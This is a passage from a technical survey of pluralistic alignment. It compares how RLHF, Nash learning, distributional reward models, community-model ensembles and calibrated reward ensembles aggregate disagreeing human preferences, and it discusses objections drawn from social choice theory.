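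Nash learning achieves this limit because its policy is preferred at least half the time to any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. At β = 4.6, a person's probability of preferring x to y exceeds one half by at most 1.15 × u(x) − 0.49 × u(y). If x is drawn from Nash learning's policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility, the average of this bound over people and responses can't be negative. So 1.15 times Nash learning's average utility must be at least 0.49 times the highest average, which makes the highest average at most 2.34 times Nash learning's.

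The guarantees for RLHF are worse, especially when training limits how far the policy can move from the starting model.

| Method | Distortion with no limit | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without bound |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

This example, based on their proof, shows how the limit causes trouble at β = 4.6. Of the responses developers sample for comparison, 99% are Z. But the starting model produces X and Y about equally often and almost never produces Z.

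| Response | Utility to 96% of people | Utility to 4% | Average utility | Win rate against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | |

Nearly all the evidence about X and Y comes from comparisons with Z, where Y does slightly better, so Y gets a higher reward than X. Z has the highest reward, but the limit keeps the policy from producing it often. RLHF therefore moves almost all the probability to Y, although about 70% of people prefer X to Y and X is five times better on average. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between X and Y and would mostly produce X. At β = 10, the same construction gives a ratio of about 600. If developers can also make some pairings unusually common in the comparisons, the ratio has no upper bound.

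These results don't measure how much utility deployed models lose. The exponential case requires a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model produces. If people compare the starting model's own responses, as in textbook RLHF, distortion can still be at least about β, and Gölz and colleagues leave the upper limit open. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' responses are closer to the exponential case.

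A rule's worst case can also be rare. Random dictatorship has unbounded distortion in theory, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found that it lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare in their four datasets. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that such guarantees can be too pessimistic about realistic data and too optimistic when people behave strategically or the data changes. For instance, the guarantee for Nash learning depends on people with weak preferences choosing almost at random. If mildly annoyed users reliably reject the grant information, Nash learning removes it too.

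The best possible average result can still leave one group badly served. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the analysis from the whole population to groups, which may overlap. Learning a separate lottery for every combination of group memberships could require 2^K lotteries for K groups, or 1,024 for ten groups, with little data for many of them.

### The objection from impossibility

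Some critics think no choice of rule can make one model serve everyone. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* concludes from Arrow's theorem that no voting rule is uniquely right for RLHF, and from Sen's theorem that a democratically trained model can't respect everyone's private preferences. The paper recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for narrower groups.

Arrow's theorem rules out only one combination of conditions, and, as Conitzer and colleagues reply, many reasonable rules remain if developers weaken the independence condition. The theorem also covers only rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. It therefore doesn't cover maximal lotteries, which return probabilities, or welfare functions that use ratings. But the theorem does mean developers can't defend their choice of rule by saying it has every attractive property.

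Sen's theorem is harder to avoid, although the paper's example doesn't produce the contradiction. Two annotators, A and B, rank three statements about a political party, which say that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. If A has the right to decide between 1 and 3, and B between 2 and 3, the result is 2, 3, 1, which is consistent and respects everything they agree on. A contradiction would arise if B ranked them 1, 2, 3, because B would then put 2 above 3, A would put 3 above 1, and both would prefer 1 to 2.

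Giving each user a separate model is consistent with Sen's theorem, because it protects each person's choice but gives up unanimity when people also have preferences about what others see. That may be a good tradeoff for private conversations.

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue more directly that no policy can be universally aligned once groups disagree and the model has to give a substantive answer. They assume that each group considers each action either acceptable or unacceptable, and they call a policy universally aligned only if everything it might do is acceptable to every group.

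One disputed action doesn't prove this. If one group accepts X and Z and another accepts Y and Z, a model can always choose Z. The conclusion follows only when no available action is acceptable to everyone, and then it is true almost by definition. It also applies to any system that must give both groups the same answer, however many rewards it uses. How often this happens is an empirical question, and groups that would reject each other's preferred answers might accept one that sets out several views.

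Habib and colleagues also argue that maximising welfare can produce a policy that fails every group. In their example, each group accepts only its own action, and the policy chooses all the actions equally often. But this equal mixture comes from an extra requirement to treat the groups alike, not from maximising total welfare. If an acceptable action is worth 1 to a group and any other is worth 0, every mixture of these actions has the same total welfare, including always choosing one group's action.

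The argument is better in the version with degrees of acceptability. Suppose each group values its own action at 1 and any other at 0.1, and needs an average of at least 0.5. With two groups, an equal mixture gives each 0.55, which is enough. With three, it gives each only 0.4, so treating everyone alike satisfies nobody, while favouring one group satisfies that group. A compromise worth 0.6 to everyone would satisfy all three, but the paper's assumptions exclude it.

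Habib and colleagues recommend procedures for handling conflict, tests of how models treat minorities, and feedback that lets people veto answers or approve several. They don't conclude that developers should stop combining preferences, and Conitzer and colleagues could accept all of their recommendations. The two groups disagree mainly about what to promise. A good voting rule can make a compromise easier to find and defend, but it can't make a group accept an answer it considers wrong.

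## Experiments with models that represent disagreement

A system that keeps people's preferences distinct doesn't have to settle every conflict during training, but it has to learn from data how people disagree and then use that information. Researchers have tested this by giving each response a range of scores, training a separate model for each community, and using a small set of reward models that disagree about as often as people do.

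### A range of scores for each response

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a way to detect hidden context, such as who the annotator was. Their reward model gives each response a probability distribution over scores instead of one number. In one version the distribution is normal, with a mean m and a standard deviation s. To predict a win rate, the model in effect draws a score for each response independently and checks which is higher:

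win rate of y over y′ = Φ((m(y) − m(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted win rate is 92%. If both are 2, it is 64%. Training chooses the means and deviations that make annotators' choices most likely. A second version, the categorical one, spreads probability over a fixed list of scores.

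The spread is meant to capture disagreement, not a shortage of data, so more data doesn't remove it. Siththaranjan and colleagues measure the spread across a dataset using explained variance, which is the variance of the responses' mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within responses. A value of 1 means that differences between responses account for all the variation in scores, and hidden context accounts for none of it.

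One experiment tested the method on a dataset with equal parts helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. With the normal version, explained variance was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but 0.53 for the combined data. The drop shows that the model detected the conflict between the two goals without labels for them.

They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about which of two responses was more helpful.

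| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row scores each response by the 1% quantile of its distribution, the level its score exceeds 99% of the time. This halved the rate of harmful preferences but lowered accuracy by two points. The improvement came from the quantile, since the categorical model without it did worse than the ordinary one. These figures are for reward models scoring existing responses, and the study did not train a chatbot with those models.

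The conflict in this data was between two labelling goals, not between people. Two goals with half the data each are probably easier to detect than many small groups that disagree about different things. The method records how much opinions of each response vary, but not whether the people who dislike one response are the same people who like another, so it doesn't supply a coherent viewpoint for a steerable model to adopt. The version that uses normal distributions can't reproduce a majority cycle either, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

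The low quantile is itself an aggregation rule. It ranks a response roughly by its value to the people who like it least, or on the goal it serves worst, which comes close to giving everyone a veto. In the Pell Grant example, if we set the value of leaving out the grant information to 0 for everyone, including it is worth −0.05 to most users, so the rule leaves it out. If we instead set the value of including it to 0, leaving it out is worth −0.8 to the low-income students, so the rule includes it. Comparisons can't settle which baseline is right, because people would make the same choices under both.

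### A model for each community

The six community models in *Modular Pluralism* (2024) are copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, that the researchers trained further on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news or social media. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment, and a large language model uses the comments in a way that depends on the kind of pluralism wanted. For Overton pluralism it summarises all of them. For steerable pluralism it selects the comment that best fits the requested perspective and answers on that basis. For distributional pluralism it reads one comment at a time, produces a probability distribution over answers for each, and averages the distributions:

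d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆

Here dᵢ is the large model's distribution given community i's comment, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If the probability of "yes" is 90% with one community's comment and 20% with another's, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a combined probability of 62%, while equal weights give 55%. The large model doesn't need retraining, so developers can use this design with a commercial model if they can see its output probabilities.

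The experiments covered six large models, including Llama-2-13B and ChatGPT, and six tasks on four datasets. Two tasks tested whether answers covered the values at stake in a situation, one with an automatic check and the other with human and GPT-4 judges. Two tested steering, one towards a stated value and the other towards the survey answers of an American demographic group. The last two compared the model's answer probabilities with a target distribution, one for moral dilemmas and the other for national opinion polls.

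On average, coverage of values rose by 68.5% and the distance from national poll results fell by 14.9%. With ChatGPT, the model's top answer matched a demographic group's most common answer 56.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the best alternative.

On the same polls, models without standard alignment training were on average 11.5% closer to national opinion than models with it, as we would expect from preference collapse. But alignment training involves more than fitting one reward, so the comparison can't show whether the single reward caused the difference.

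Only 51.2% of community comments showed up in the large model's final answer, and about a third of the sentences in those answers didn't come from any community. Keeping views distinct inside a system therefore doesn't guarantee that users will see them.

The communities were also mostly American. The improvement on national polls was largest for the United States, at 25.8%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3%. Adding a community model trained on texts about African or Asian culture brought answers 5 to 7% closer to polls from that region, without harming results elsewhere. This is an advantage of the modular design, although a model trained on what a community's members publish may still fail to reflect their views.

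Someone must also set the weights. Population shares are a natural choice when the communities divide up a population, but news sources and online forums don't divide one up. With equal weights, a community's influence depends on how developers draw the boundaries, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. If developers split one of three communities in two, its combined weight rises from a third to a half, even though nobody's views have changed. No choice of weights can restore a view that none of the models represents.

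These results are from 2024, and the large models involved are several generations old. They show that the design worked then, but not how much it would improve a current model.

### An ensemble that matches the win rates

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble, a small weighted set of reward models, and treat each model as a voter for the response it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. They measure the error as the average squared difference between these shares. The method doesn't require annotators to be grouped into communities or even identified.

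Several rankings help because a single ranking must predict, for every pair of options, that either 0% or 100% of voters prefer the first to the second. For the 23 voters, whose majorities form a cycle, the best single ranking is BCA.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | BCA alone | ABC, BCA and CAB equally | Four rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52% | 0% | 67% | 52% |
| B over C | 57% | 100% | 67% | 57% |
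| C over A | 65% | 100% | 67% | 65% |
| Mean squared error | | 0.194 | 0.0105 | 0 |

The last column gives ABC a weight of 8/23, BCA 5/23, CAB 4/23 and CBA 6/23, and it fits exactly. For m responses to one prompt, there is always an ensemble of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings that fits exactly. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the number of responses, even when given every win rate.

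An approximate fit needs few reward models, however many people and prompts there are. The proof is to draw k people at random and weight their reward functions equally. If a share p of the population prefers y to y′, the share in the sample has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected average squared error over all pairs is therefore within the same bound, so at least one set of k people must do that well. An average squared error of 0.01, which typically means being off by about ten percentage points, needs at most 25 reward models.

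An ensemble can have an average error of 0.01 without representing a group that makes up 10% of the population. Dropping that group and scaling up everyone else changes each win rate by at most ten percentage points.

Since developers can't observe people's reward functions directly, the practical method builds the ensemble one reward model at a time. It trains the first model to predict the share of annotators who prefer each response. It trains each later model with a focus on the remaining errors, then resets all the weights. Halpern and colleagues built ensembles of eight reward models from Llama-3-8B, using four datasets with several judgments per pair of responses.

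| Dataset | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

On held-out prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat the lowest error any single reward could achieve when treated as a voter, and improvement levelled off at around six. The judgments in PersonalLLM, by far the largest dataset, came from other reward models, not people. Each pair also had so few judgments that some of the measured error is sampling noise. With a true 60/40 split and four judges, this noise adds 0.06 to the error of even a perfect ensemble.

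The comparison with a single reward is less one-sided than it looks, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward can predict probabilities between 0% and 100%. Its predictions for the 23 voters have an error of about 0.0064, which is lower than that of the three equally weighted rankings. The argument for treating a single reward as one voter is that strong optimisation makes a policy behave like one voter. An ensemble protects against this because developers can train a separate policy on each reward model, and the policies still disagree however strongly each one is optimised.

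Halpern and colleagues compared the reward models without training those policies. They generated 100 answers to each of 50 new prompts and ranked the answers with each model. The rankings differed considerably, though least on Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset. But on the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, the answers that five reward models ranked highest were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in tone and emphasis. Ensembles trained on general chatbot data may mostly capture disagreements about style.

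### Proportional policies and smaller sets of rankings

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims for proportionality more directly, with a single policy that gives each response a probability close to the share of people who like it best. Comparisons don't reveal that share, but they set an upper limit on it. If 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C, at most 10 can have C as their favourite. A response's share of first choices therefore can't exceed its lowest win rate against any other response, and the method sets probabilities in proportion to these limits.

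For the 23 voters, the limits are 8, 11 and 10, so the method gives A, B and C 28%, 38% and 34%. Their actual shares of first choices are 35%, 39% and 26%. With only two responses, the method reproduces a 60/40 split exactly. With many responses, it can do much worse. No method that uses only comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, where M is the number of responses.

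Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing a majority winner. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy beat random recommendations 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. But it recommended every film with a probability of at least about half the share of people who ranked it first, while RLHF never recommended some people's favourites. A small language model trained on simulated colour preferences showed the same tradeoff. On more realistic prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying the preferences, the proportional method differed little from a standard one.

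If annotators give full rankings, developers can look for a few rankings that represent them all. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study three standards for the chosen rankings. Two can always be met. One requires the rankings to preserve how often each response appears near the top, and the other requires them to represent any large enough group that agrees on a set of top responses. The third requires them to preserve pairwise preferences, so if a third of people prefer A to B, at least one of three chosen rankings must also put A above B. ABC, BCA and CAB meet all three standards for the 23 voters, but for some populations no set of rankings meets the pairwise standard.

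The pairwise standard can always be met if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the responses can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. It can also be met if people can be ordered so that opinion on each pair of responses switches at most once along the order. Disagreement along one left–right dimension is therefore easier to compress into a single reward than disagreement along several.

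### Objections and replies

Many different populations can produce the same win rates. The four-ranking ensemble above matches the 23 voters on every pairwise comparison, but it puts B first with weight 5/23 and C first with weight 10/23, whereas 9/23 of the voters put B first and 6/23 put C first. A system that picked one of the four rankings at random, by weight, and gave its top answer would therefore give C far too often, even though the ensemble's win rates are perfectly calibrated.

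In the paper on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues aim to find an ensemble that fits the comparisons, and they don't claim to recover the real groups. They say developers would need richer data, such as rankings or choices from larger sets, to get first choices right. Wu and Bodhwani add that a component that predicts comparisons well may not correspond to any community or set of values, so developers should check their interpretation with people. This matters most when a system offers users a reward model as "theirs".

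A model that represents disagreement also needs a way to choose which answer to give. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers, letting the user choose a policy, or sampling one according to the weights, but none of these works when a system must take one action on behalf of many people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) chooses the answer by vote. Each annotator's reward model is a weighted combination of a few shared reward functions, so a new person needs only a new set of weights. A jury of these models ranks the candidate answers, and instant runoff picks the winner. Freedman chose this rule because near-duplicate answers don't change its result. In tests with simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, the jury's membership and the voting rule both substantially affected the outcome.

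This is close to the simulated vote that Conitzer and colleagues describe, so representation and explicit aggregation are easy to combine. Shapira, Xiong and Singh work on both. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, they describe calibrated ensembles and methods for building a small portfolio of policies, chosen so that for each of many aggregation rules, at least one policy does nearly as well as possible. People can then compare actual policies before committing to a rule.

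The third objection is that some views don't deserve representation. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should align AI to what people aspire to, which often differs from what they prefer in the moment. They want systems to aim at competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They welcome pluralism within these limits, including Overton pluralism on questions such as growth versus conservation, but reject it for views that breach them, even common ones. They cite figures suggesting that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and object to a model that would reproduce such views in proportion to how common they are.

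They answer the charge that this is undemocratic by arguing that a fair procedure can still endorse a bad norm, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever annotators a company paid. In response to the objection that the floor is Western, they argue that accuracy and competence are judged against external benchmarks rather than by what a population likes, though they grant that relying on such benchmarks is also a choice rooted in a tradition.

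The floor may exclude fewer views than they want. They report that physical punishment at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions. Evidence that it causes harm counts against the claim that it is necessary, but not against the view that parents have a right to decide whether to use it. Ruling out that view requires another moral commitment, which the floor doesn't contain.

Halpern and colleagues propose removing outliers as a partial answer. They score each reward model by how often it disagrees with a random person about a random pair. A reward model is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest score any reward could achieve, plus a margin that grows with the calibration error. They prove that outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, so developers can remove them with limited damage to calibration.

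The guarantee is weak where people disagree most. In MultiPref, where the average majority is 63%, even the best reward would disagree with a random annotator about 37% of the time. At β = 3, an outlier would have to disagree more than three times as often, or over 111% of the time, which is impossible. A β low enough to allow outliers lets them hold more than half the weight. Removing outliers also targets unusual views rather than harmful ones, so it can delete a harmless minority taste but can't remove a prejudice that most people share.

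Halpern and colleagues also defend keeping their ensembles small as a form of bounded personalisation. Users choose among a few policies that developers can inspect, instead of each getting a model that confirms what they already believe. Developers could apply Kazeev and Phan's floor, or a different one, to each policy before release. For the most contested topics, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than calibration, though they warn that answers that look neutral can frame the question in a biased way.
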